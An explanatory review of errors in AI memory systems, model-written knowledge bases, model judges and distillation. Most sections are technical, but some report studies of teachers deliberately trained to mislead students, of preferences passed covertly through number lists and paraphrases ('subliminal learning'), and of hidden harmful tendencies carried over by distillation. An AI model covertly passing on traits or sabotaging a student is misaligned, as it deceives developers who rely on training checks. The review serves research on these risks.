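*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces errors in memory systems from storing a fact to answering a question. These systems extract facts about a user from conversations and store them as text for later. The main test had 20 simulated users, about 30,000 rounds of conversation, 14,948 facts that a system should store and 3,467 questions. GPT-4o wrote the final answers for every system and also scored the results. The table gives percentages.

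| System | Facts it should have stored and did | Stored entries that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Zep | Not available | Not available | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
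| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

The system that stored the most facts gave the best answers, and the one that stored the fewest gave the worst. Most failed updates were omissions. For example, if a system never stored a user's old job title, it had nothing to replace when the user got promoted. Systems rarely made a wrong update, but Chen and colleagues warn against finding this reassuring, since so few facts reached the update step.

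A comparison of only six systems can't prove that poor extraction caused the poor answers. A second version of the test gives better evidence. It padded each user's history with irrelevant conversation to about a million tokens. Mem0 then stored only 3.2% of the facts it should have, and its share of correct answers fell from 53.0% to 28.1%. MemOS still extracted well, and its share of correct answers fell by less than three percentage points. The padding may also have made the right entry harder to find, so poor extraction may not explain all of Mem0's drop.

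Chen and colleagues also planted falsehoods in some conversations by having the assistant say something untrue about the user, which the user let pass. In one example, the assistant recalled support from "Linda and Mark", the user's reply named Linda and Joseph, and the system stored Mark. The five systems whose memories could be inspected stored between 19% and 55% of the planted falsehoods. MemOS, which found the most true facts, also stored the most false ones. Meeting transcripts pose the same risk when somebody misstates a colleague's promise and nobody objects.

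These error rates are far higher than the 2.4% in Wild and colleagues' test. The conversations were long, full of distractions and written to be difficult, and the systems date from 2025. The answer key also has some errors, as human annotators rated about 96% of a large sample correct. An office with tidy contracts should expect an error rate closer to 2.4%, but one that compiles years of chat messages may see a higher rate.

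### Stores written from the teacher's memory

When a teacher model writes entries from memory, there is no source passage to check them against. The largest stores of this kind are the versions of GPTKB, which a group based mainly in Dresden built from what OpenAI's models generated without source texts. GPTKB consists of *triples*, or three-part facts, such as "Neustadt Dresden, postal code, 01099".

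Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, describe how they built the newest version, GPTKB 2.0:

1. The program starts with a single name, Vannevar Bush, and asks GPT-5.1 for facts about him.
2. The cheaper GPT-5-mini separates plain values, such as postal codes, from the names of people, places and other things.
3. For each name, the program finds the five most similar names in the store. GPT-5-mini decides whether the new name refers to any of them, using the fact it came from. "Munich" among an actor's notable works is a film, and "Munich" among Europe's major cities is a city.
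4. If the name is new, GPT-5.1 writes a short description of it, and the program later asks for facts about that thing, with the description in the prompt.

Repeating these steps took 47.7 million model calls. The table compares the three versions. The accuracy figures come from automated checks of 1,000 facts per version against web search results. The checks could neither confirm nor clearly refute the remaining facts.

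| Version | Teacher | Facts | Cost | Running time | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% | 0.5% |

The checks changed between versions, so the figures in the table are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is large. People also checked facts from the two later versions by hand. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of 100 facts were true and 14% were false. For GPTKB 2.0, 94.5% of 200 facts were true and 2% were false, which is four times the false rate found by the automated check. Four errors in 200 are consistent with an actual error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million false facts in the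 whole store.

The errors are more common among obscure subjects. About 37% of the subjects in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers. The check found no evidence of existence for 4.6% of these missing subjects, compared with 2% of all subjects in the store. The 2024 version contains inventions such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", which the model seems to have produced by counting up from a real name.

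A teacher model working from memory also mixes up things with similar names. GPTKB 2.0 was wrong in 9 of 100 cases where it treated two different names as the same thing. This matching step cut the store's list of eurozone members from 365 to 30, but the real number is 21. The 2024 version, which did less matching, had five entries for the river Elbe under different spellings. Three gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km, so a user's answer would depend on which entry the lookup found.

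Omissions are common as well. Of 318,000 facts about spouses in the 2024 version, only 8,000 also appeared with the spouses reversed. A lookup for the second spouse would usually find nothing about the marriage, even though the store records it.

A correct entry can still mislead if it lacks context. In Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), *GPTKB 2.0*, the automated judge normally saw a description of each fact's subject. Without the description, the share of facts it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80%, and the share it rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%, because it could not tell, for example, which Munich a fact was about. A small model that receives only the triple lacks the same context.

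GPTKB 2.0 records how it matched each name, but gives no source for the fact itself. Its builders call this a limitation and describe the store as an approximation of what the model believes. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) offers a free web tool that builds such a store for any topic and almost any model, so the work no longer takes a research group.

### How often current models state false facts

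A model's error rate depends heavily on who chooses the facts. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, contrast the 75% accuracy of GPTKB v1.5 with GPT-4.1's 90% on MMLU. Exam writers choose the questions on an exam, whereas GPTKB collects what the model generates, including entries on subjects that no exam covers.

Harder questions produce far more errors, even from the best models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. It gave a wrong answer to only 11% of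 the questions it didn't get right, so overall it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

Gemini's pattern is clearly better for a teacher writing a store from memory, though it is debatable which is better for a chatbot. Counting only right and wrong answers, about 24% of Fable's were false, compared with about 7% of Gemini's. When an entry is missing, the lookup fails, so the system can detect the gap and try another source, but it gets no such signal when an entry is false.

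A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones on the original version of the test. The scores understate how much models have improved since then, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy. The questions are still deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often models get everyday facts wrong, let alone facts that a teacher copies from a supplied document. But a small model mostly needs help with obscure facts, which are the ones a teacher remembers least reliably.

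### Checking the quotation

Wild and colleagues check entries compiled from documents with an exact-quote gate, which searches the transcript for each claim's quotation and confirms that the words belong to a real speaker and turn. The gate drops any claim that fails, without trying to repair it. It rejected 29 of 2,724 claims, typically because the teacher had put its own paraphrase in quotation marks.

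Passing the gate proves only that somebody said the quoted words, not that they support the entry. An entry saying that Alder Freight must give 30 days' notice of a price rise could quote the clause about ending the contract, and it would still pass. If the 2.4% rate of unsupported claims in the press-conference test held for the 2,695 accepted claims, about 65 would be unsupported, more than twice as many as the gate stopped. The falsehoods planted in HaluMem would also pass, because the assistant did say "Linda and Mark".

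A few more lines of code can close some of these gaps. The program can convert "thirty" to 30 and then require every number in the claim to appear in the quotation, which would reject the 13-day notice period. It can also extend each quotation to the end of the sentence, so that "on orders over $500" isn't cut off. The number rule will reject some correct entries, such as an end date that the teacher calculated from a start date and a length. A person or another model can check the rejected entries.

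None of these checks catch omissions, because the gate examines only what the teacher wrote. To find omissions, code can search the documents for phrases such as "days' notice" and "is withdrawn" and list every matching passage that has no entry. Huerta's method of testing a wiki with questions from its sources finds omissions more thoroughly but costs more.

### Using a second model as judge

Having a second model judge whether a claim follows from its quotation takes little compute, but it is less certain how well this works. Jo's gate blocked all ten corrupted entries in a 16-case test, but a gate that catches only 74% of errors would also block all ten about one time in 20. In Cochran's study, an automated scorer matched human annotators on only 65–69% of claims.

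The wording of the judge's task makes a large difference. Cochran's two model judges mostly agreed on how well an answer connected different papers, which the instructions defined by something they could count (rank correlation 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). They barely agreed on how well an answer stuck to its sources in general (0.04). A gate should therefore ask a question such as "Does this sentence give 30 days as the notice period for ending the contract?" instead of asking for a rating out of ten.

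A judge can also share the teacher's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, with mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Checking a good teacher's entries with an equally good model from another company therefore helps less than one might hope.

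Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, since it marked down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Suppose a judge checks 240 false entries from memory and is mistaken about half of them. If it shares the teacher's mistake in 60% of those cases, it approves 72 false entries. It would approve 40 if it shared the mistake in only a third of them, the rate expected by chance on multiple-choice questions. Entries aren't multiple-choice questions, so two models would rarely give the same wrong year by chance. When they do agree on one, a likely reason is that both learned it from the same false page.

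Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study with the title "Nine judges, two effective votes". By a standard formula, $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

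$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth only two when $\rho$ is about 0.44.

In all these tests, models answered from memory. A judge with the contract clause in its prompt doesn't need to know anything about Alder Freight, so shared false beliefs should matter much less. It might still misread an ambiguous clause in the same way as the teacher, and these studies don't measure how often that happens. An office can roughly estimate how often its judge misses errors by corrupting 100 good entries in the ways listed in the table of errors and counting how many the judge catches. Real errors are probably subtler than planted ones, so the judge will tend to catch fewer of them.

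### Consulting a second source

When an entry accurately copies a document that is wrong, only evidence from outside that document can reveal the error. If the minutes give one end date for the Alder Freight contract and the contract gives another, code can flag the conflict once both dates are in the store. The second document must be independent of the first, because a monthly report that copied its dates from the minutes would repeat any error in them.

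For stores written from memory, a second source is the only real check. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory and checked a sample claim by claim. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%. Many of the unsettled claims may be true, but a filter that accepts only supported claims would discard them all, nearly a third of the text, while one that rejects only contradicted claims would let them all in.

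How a checker searches for evidence can bias the result. Saeed and Razniewski looked up each subject by name alone, so that the generated article couldn't influence which evidence they found. The checks on the first GPTKB used searches that combined the subject with the model's answer. Such searches are likely to turn up pages that mention both, including pages that repeat the same mistake.

Checks against outside sources are also limited by what those sources cover. About 43% of the subjects in *LLMpedia* had no Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski then searched 133 selected websites, such as other encyclopaedias and government pages, which supported 57.6% of the claims for which they had usable evidence. A second source is least likely to exist for obscure facts, which are also the ones most in need of checking.

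### What a gate leaves behind

A gate has two rates that matter: the share of bad entries it catches, $c$, and the share of good entries it wrongly rejects, $f$. If a share $b$ of entries was bad beforehand, the share afterwards is

$$b'=\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to the store of 10,000 entries, with a gate that wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | No gate | Gate catches 40% | Gate catches 80% |
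|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entries left | 240 | 144 | 48 |
| Supported entries left | 9,760 | 9,272 | 9,272 |
| Share unsupported | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Three-entry answers fully supported | 93% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The better gate rejects 680 entries, but 488 of them are good, because good entries far outnumbered bad ones to begin with. Deleting all 680 would remove 192 errors but create 488 omissions. A person spending 30 seconds on each could review them in under six hours, compared with 83 hours for the full store.

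A second gate of the same quality would cut the 48 remaining bad entries to about ten if its mistakes were independent of the first gate's. If it made mostly the same mistakes and caught only 20% of those entries, 38 would remain. Either way, it would wrongly reject about 460 more good entries. It is therefore better to combine two different kinds of check, such as a number rule and a model judge, than two similar judges.

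### Auditing a random sample

An office needs $b$ and $c$ to do the calculation for a gate, and it can't know either without having people read some entries. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a procedure on known cases. If a careful person checks 300 random entries and finds no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds per entry. In a store of 10,000 entries, an error rate just under 1% still means nearly 100 bad entries.

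This test is good at exposing bad stores, but it also fails many acceptable ones. Without a gate, 2.4% of entries are unsupported, and a random sample of 300 would contain no errors less than once in 1,000 audits. The better gate reduces the unsupported share to 0.5%, but a sample of 300 would still contain at least one error 79% of the time. A single error raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that such a store is below 1%, an office could check about 1,050 entries, which would take just under nine hours, and allow up to five errors. Even then, a store at 0.5% would pass only slightly more than half the time.

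The office must draw the sample from the store after all the checks have run, and draw a new one after each repair. If it corrects the errors it found and checks the same 300 entries again, it will find none, but it will have learned nothing about the other 9,700.

Auditors also make mistakes. Cochran's two annotators disagreed on 6 of 100 claims. In *LLMpedia*'s check of its automated judge, the annotator saw each verdict before agreeing or disagreeing with it, which may have made agreement more likely. The check still found a bias in the judge, which had marked 33 of 99 claims as contradicted by the evidence, while the annotator counted only 24. It is safer for an auditor to read the passage and decide before seeing the model's verdict.

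An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one type of entry. If only 2% of an office's entries are about notice periods, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them, too few to reveal any but very common errors. The office could check all 200 of its notice periods in less than two hours, and use random samples for entries where a mistake would do less harm.

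## How a teacher's errors pass into a student's weights

The only way to find a mistake in a student's weights is to prompt the student and check its answers. The training method strongly affects how many of the teacher's mistakes reach the student, and some methods copy nearly all of them.

### A planted error

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained several teachers to make a mistake that is easy to count. Each model received eight products or product reviews and had to return a list with an ID and a score for each. In the teachers' training data, about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then ended 19–22% of their own lists early. The students had trained on complete lists and ended at most one in 808 early.

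The researchers then trained the students with on-policy distillation, using forward KL in some runs and reverse KL in others, with the same prompts and 42 training steps. They also tried sequence-level distillation for comparison.

The table gives the teacher's error rate in per cent and the rise in the student's error rate in percentage points. The last column gives the student's final error rate in per cent.

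| Student | Teacher's rate | Rise with forward KL | Rise with reverse KL | Rate after sequence-level distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4 | 13.4 | under 0.05 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8 | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0 | 19.7 | under 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 22.0 | 16.4 | 0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.0 | 14.8 | −0.1 | 22.6 |
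| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 20.8 | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0 |

After sequence-level distillation, the student made the error about as often as the teacher did. This matters most for compiled facts, because most methods of training facts into weights use text that a teacher wrote.

Other planted errors showed the same difference between forward and reverse KL. The one most like a wrong notice period was a database query for two rows instead of one, a mistake of a single digit. The teacher made this mistake in 12.9% of the queries where it was possible. When every training question involved this choice, students trained with forward KL made the mistake 13.5% of the time, while those trained with reverse KL never made it in 1,700 samples.

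The students learned a longer error only in part. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to replace the seventh ID with a specific made-up code, ten tokens long. After forward-KL training, the students wrote a nonexistent ID in that position in 12% of samples, but never the teacher's code. Searching a student's output for the teacher's known mistakes would miss errors like these.

### Why reverse KL held the error back

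After the seventh item, a model either ends the list or continues it. Let $p$ be the student's probability of ending it and $q$ the teacher's. Training shifts the student's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For each visit to this point, and leaving out the learning rate, the shifts are

$$\text{forward: } 2(q-p) \qquad \text{reverse: } 2p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

With a student probability of 0.0007 and a teacher probability of 0.2:

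- forward: $2(0.2-0.0007)\approx 0.4$
- reverse: $2\times 0.0007\times 0.9993\times 5.88\approx 0.008$

The push from reverse KL is nearly 50 times weaker. The disagreement in the square brackets is large, but the formula multiplies it by the student's own tiny probability. In practice, the student ends a list early so rarely that the teacher almost never grades that choice. Forward KL doesn't multiply by the student's probability, because it trains the student toward the token the teacher would have chosen. As the student's probability rises, the two pushes become more alike, and at $p=0.1$ they are 0.2 and 0.15.

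Li and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training signal at that single decision. They kept reverse KL but made its signal there as strong as forward KL's, without changing the signal's direction or any other part of the training. The student then picked up the error in every run, and it appeared in about 20% of the Qwen3 student's lists and 24% of the Llama student's. On Qwen3, just tripling the signal raised the error rate by 7 points.

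They also tried the opposite, weakening forward KL's signal at that decision to match reverse KL's. This stopped the transfer on Llama but only halved it on Qwen3, where training on other tokens must also have affected the decision.

Two other possible causes, smaller weight changes and missing teacher scores for early endings, did not explain why the error spread less under reverse KL. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the weights slightly more than forward KL did, but it ended with a rise of 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL. The error also barely spread within 42 steps when the researchers calculated reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, which made the teacher score an early ending even when the student hadn't generated one.

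The formula treats wrong and right tokens the same, so a method that keeps out a teacher's rare mistakes may well keep out its rare facts too, though Li and colleagues tested only mistakes. The same problem led Thinking Machines to train on its company documents before using on-policy distillation.

### When the error gets through anyway

Reverse KL can delay an error without stopping it. When Li and colleagues extended training from 42 steps to 210, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the error and ended with error rates of 17–20%, close to the teacher's. The other five runs had error rates near zero. On the same task, two of eight OLMo runs and one of 24 Llama runs also reached about the teacher's rate. The formula doesn't predict these differences, and the researchers claim only that it explains the direction of the effect, not its speed.

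A student that already makes the mistake, even very rarely, can adopt it within the original 42 steps. In one Qwen3 student, the error rate started at 0.11% and rose by about 12 percentage points, while in another it started at 0.05% and rose by one point. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the threshold for the starting error rate was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before distillation begins, how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors. For errors this rare, being 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 samples with no errors. That is practical when a program can do the checking, such as counting the items in each list, but not when an office would need people to read 3,000 answers about contracts.

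Correcting a student's frequent error can also teach it a rare error from the teacher. In one experiment, researchers made a student that often continued past the end of a list but never ended one early. Training it with reverse KL on a teacher with a planted early-ending error fixed the overrun by making the student more likely to end lists, but the student then ended 9% of them too soon. A teacher without the planted error fixed the overrun just as well and caused almost no early endings.

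Some recent training methods push a student beyond its teacher by exaggerating the difference between the teacher and the student's starting point. This amplified the planted error where it was already present but didn't usually introduce it. One student started with the error in 1.3% of its lists. Ordinary reverse KL raised that rate by 20 percentage points, and the exaggerated version raised it by 48, to more than twice the teacher's rate.

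The delay may also occur only with isolated mistakes and short runs. In a mathematics test with about 57 times as much training, the student came to use nearly all of the teacher's typical phrases, including ones that did not appear in 1,024 of its earlier samples.

### Why the most likely output missed the error

Developers often test a model with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a student has copied its teacher exactly and, after the seventh item in a list, gives a probability of 0.8 to continuing and 0.2 to stopping. Greedy decoding continues every time, so the test finds no errors. If the student instead samples each token in proportion to its probability, a fifth of the lists end early.

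After forward-KL training, about 13% of the Qwen3 students' sampled lists ended early, even though 99.7% of their greedy outputs were valid. On Llama and OLMo, greedy decoding did reveal some damage, with valid outputs falling to 89–94% compared with a possible maximum of 95.3%.

An office that always uses greedy decoding might rarely see such an error. But many chat programs sample by default, and a differently worded question could make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. It is safer to test the student on sampled answers as well.

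The scoring rule also affects which saved version of a student is chosen. In 13 cases where the saved versions included both healthy and failing students, a rule that ignored unreadable outputs picked a failing version eight times, compared with about four times expected from random choice. Counting unreadable outputs as zero avoided every failing version.

A script can test the student's factual answers against the store. If the office has 200 checked notice periods, the script can query the student ten times about each one and compare the 2,000 sampled answers with the entries. If the student gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that it will appear at least once in ten samples.

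### Copying and smoothing in translation

Planted errors are easy to count, but ordinary teachers make many different mistakes. Dankers and Raunak (2025) examined some of these in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each of five language directions, had them translate the source sentences from those pairs, and trained smaller students on the translations. For comparison, they trained baseline models of the students' size on the original pairs.

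The students translated better than the baselines, but they also memorised more. They reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations word for word, in relative terms, even though they had seen only the 18% or so that the teachers had reproduced.

The gap was much larger for *extractive memorisation*, in which a model produces the full memorised translation from no more than three-quarters of the source sentence. For example, a student given only the Polish words for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" added "football" because the full sentence in its training data had mentioned it. Among the translations they reproduced, the students did this 57% more often than the baselines, though less often than their teachers. The students also memorised parts of the teachers' output. One student, unlike its teacher, added a website's name to a translation even when the source did not contain it.

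The students also hallucinated more than the baselines. On average, they got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often, though the increase varied widely and did not appear in Polish-to-English translation. All of these failures are rare in ordinary use, so they would barely affect an average quality score.

But the students handled the worst training data better than their teachers. Their translations of badly matched sentence pairs scored higher on an automatic quality metric than those of the teachers or the baselines. The students also reproduced very little of the teachers' low-confidence output.

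Dankers and Raunak reduced the copying by briefly training each teacher on 500,000 of its best sentence pairs before it generated the students' training data. The students' repeated-phrase hallucinations fell by 59%, and extractive memorisation fell by about 24% on average, with large differences between languages. Translation quality stayed about the same.

### Random and systematic errors

A student learns patterns that recur in its training data, so it learns a mistake the teacher repeats as readily as it learns a fact. When the teacher's mistakes vary, no single one recurs often enough to compete with the right answer.

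Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, worked this out for students that fit a straight line to a teacher's noisy answers. In the simplest case, the student learns a single number by averaging $n$ answers. Its expected squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the teacher's consistent bias and $\sigma$ is the typical size of its random error. Suppose a teacher estimates how many days a delivery takes. Its answers are two days too high on average and vary by about five days. With one answer, the expected squared error is $4+25=29$. With 100, it is $4+0.25=4.25$, and almost all of that comes from the bias. No number of further answers will bring the student's error below two days.

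The same distinction applies to facts that aren't averages, such as a notice period. Suppose the teacher writes 100 training texts about Alder Freight's 30-day notice period, and the student learns to give each number as often as the texts do.

| How the teacher errs | What the texts contain | Student's most likely answer | Wrong answers when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated slips | 30 days in 90 texts, ten different wrong numbers in the rest | 30 days | 10% |
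| Sometimes applies the revoked amendment | 30 days in 60 texts, 60 days in 40 | 30 days | 40% |
| Usually applies the revoked amendment | 30 days in 40 texts, 60 days in 60 | 60 days | 60% |

Greedy decoding removes the wrong answers in the first two rows, but in the third it turns a 60% error rate into 100%.

A teacher's random slip can become a systematic error if the teacher writes many texts from one extracted fact. A teacher that rereads the contract before writing each text, as in Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph, may misread "thirty" once or twice in 100 attempts. But if it extracts the fact once, as "13 days", and writes all 100 texts from that note, every text will contain the same mistake. An office that extracts facts first should therefore check them before the teacher expands them, when it has one sentence to check instead of 100 texts.

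Asking the teacher for several answers to each question also reduces random error. Cui and Pei tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the teacher and a compressed GPT-2 as the student. On biomedical questions, the similarity between the student's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.319 with one teacher answer to 0.353 with five, and to 0.365 when they averaged the five. The gain is modest, and repeated answers won't help with a clause the teacher misreads every time.

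### What happens to confidence

A user who can't look up the source of an answer needs another way to judge how reliable the answer is. The student's probabilities or a confidence figure in its output could help, but distillation can make both misleading.

Training on a single answer can hide the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose the teacher gives 1989 and 1998 equal probability as the year a factory opened, and happens to write 1998. The student trains only on 1998, so it can't learn that the teacher gave 1989 the same probability. In one of Cui and Pei's tests, GPT-2's students gave a narrower range of answers than their teacher. In another, where all the students trained on the same fixed teacher answers, their answers varied about as much as the teacher's or slightly more, so the effect depends on the set-up.

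Matching the teacher's probabilities preserves that doubt, but can also pass on unjustified certainty. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that averaged 74.5% confidence on algebra problems but got 44.7% right. A student trained on its probabilities had 48% confidence and got 26.6% right. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the answers from the teacher's internal state. The probe had 52% confidence and got 50.3% right, and a student trained on its predictions had 35.5% confidence and got 29.4% right. The teacher's internal state evidently held a better estimate of the answers than its output did.

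*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested students on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and found that their stated confidence also followed the labels they had trained on, even though their training material included no trivia. Training on the model's own stated confidence corrected almost none of its overconfidence.

The problem takes another form when the teacher has information that the student lacks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, used the same model as teacher and student but gave only the teacher extra material, such as a worked solution. On science questions, one such method raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 31% to 49% and its stated confidence from 90% to 97%. The paper describes this as worsening overconfidence, but in its own figures the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows in all eight comparisons, because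 accuracy rose more than confidence.

The stronger evidence of harm is that the model's stated confidence could no longer be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. On tasks that required choosing and using software tools, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, and the model gave almost every answer with near-certain confidence.

Prompt distillation creates the same imbalance, because the teacher can read the contract and the student can't. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by having the student try each training question several times. They then replace the confidence figure in the training text with the share of attempts that were right, and change nothing else. On the tool tasks, this lowered stated confidence to 70%, close to the accuracy of 71%. On the science questions, it lowered confidence too far, to 38%, when accuracy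 was 50%. The method normally needs known answers, which an office could take from a checked store.

A teacher's grades can also favour wrong answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students answer each question 16 times and compared the training signal for right and wrong attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the signal favoured a wrong attempt on 65.6% of the questions in SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. A larger teacher didn't solve the problem, since the figure was 59.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On mathematics questions, the figure for the same models was 35–39%.

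The researchers then deliberately trained teachers to mislead students while keeping their own accuracy. One such teacher scored 84% on a test of everyday knowledge, but its student's score fell from 74% to 26%. On factual questions, the misled students often gave fluent, false answers when they should have expressed doubt. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the students learned to guess from their teachers. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from teachers altered to do harm, but the result shows that a teacher's own test score doesn't reliably predict what its students will learn.

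Most of this evidence comes from single questions. For agents that carry out multi-step tasks, the review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (September 2026) calls the transfer of well-judged confidence to smaller students "largely untested".

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who reported this in 2025, called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. It has four steps:

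1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

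Students trained on a teacher's numbers sometimes name the teacher's favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Such a teacher differs from the student mainly in the weights that produce the preference, so imitating its numbers can push the student's weights toward the same preference. The numbers have no such connection to the preference in a model with different starting weights.

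An office that trains an open model on text from Claude or GPT therefore wouldn't normally meet this condition. It would meet it if a copy of the small model wrote the training text, as in several of the methods for training facts into a model.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the size of the adapter. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 9.1% of answers with an adapter of rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

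The prompt mattered just as much. The training examples began with Qwen's standard instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test, the rank-32 student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. When they used an instruction naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rank-8 student named the wolf 97.9% of the time. For two other animals, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

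These results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile, but how far it extends is still unclear. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by training OpenAI's models through a service whose method isn't public. Nief and colleagues saw no effect from number lists on Llama 3.1, yet *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports passing a preference for tigers to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 through paraphrases of ordinary text. The researchers had told the teacher to preserve the meaning and had filtered its paraphrases more strictly than they filtered numbers. Teachers that compile documents into training text write many paraphrases like these.

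Reverse KL doesn't offer general protection either. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Askin and colleagues in which on-policy distillation with reverse KL passed on hidden harmful tendencies more strongly than training on the teacher's text did. A tendency that slightly affects many common tokens can pass to the student without the student first making one rare choice.

### What filtering can and can't remove

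Filtering works on mistakes that a program or judge can recognise in the text. If a teacher ends 200 of 1,000 lists early and a filter removes 180 of them, 20 bad lists remain among 820, or 2.4%. A student trained on the filtered text should make far fewer errors.

Even a few remaining errors can matter. When a teacher made the planted error in only 2.25% of its lists, training with forward KL gave the student about two-thirds of that error rate within 84 steps. Li and colleagues gave the Qwen3 student its 0.11% error rate by including just 25 shortened lists in its earlier training, and later training with reverse KL raised that rate by 12 percentage points. If an office trains a student on filtered text and then has the same flawed teacher grade the student, it could lose much of the benefit of filtering. Using the student's original model for the second stage, as Thinking Machines did,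 avoids reusing the flawed teacher.

On-policy distillation leaves much less of the teacher's output to filter, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. A program can discard the student's bad outputs, but the teacher's preference for a wrong token may not appear in any of them.

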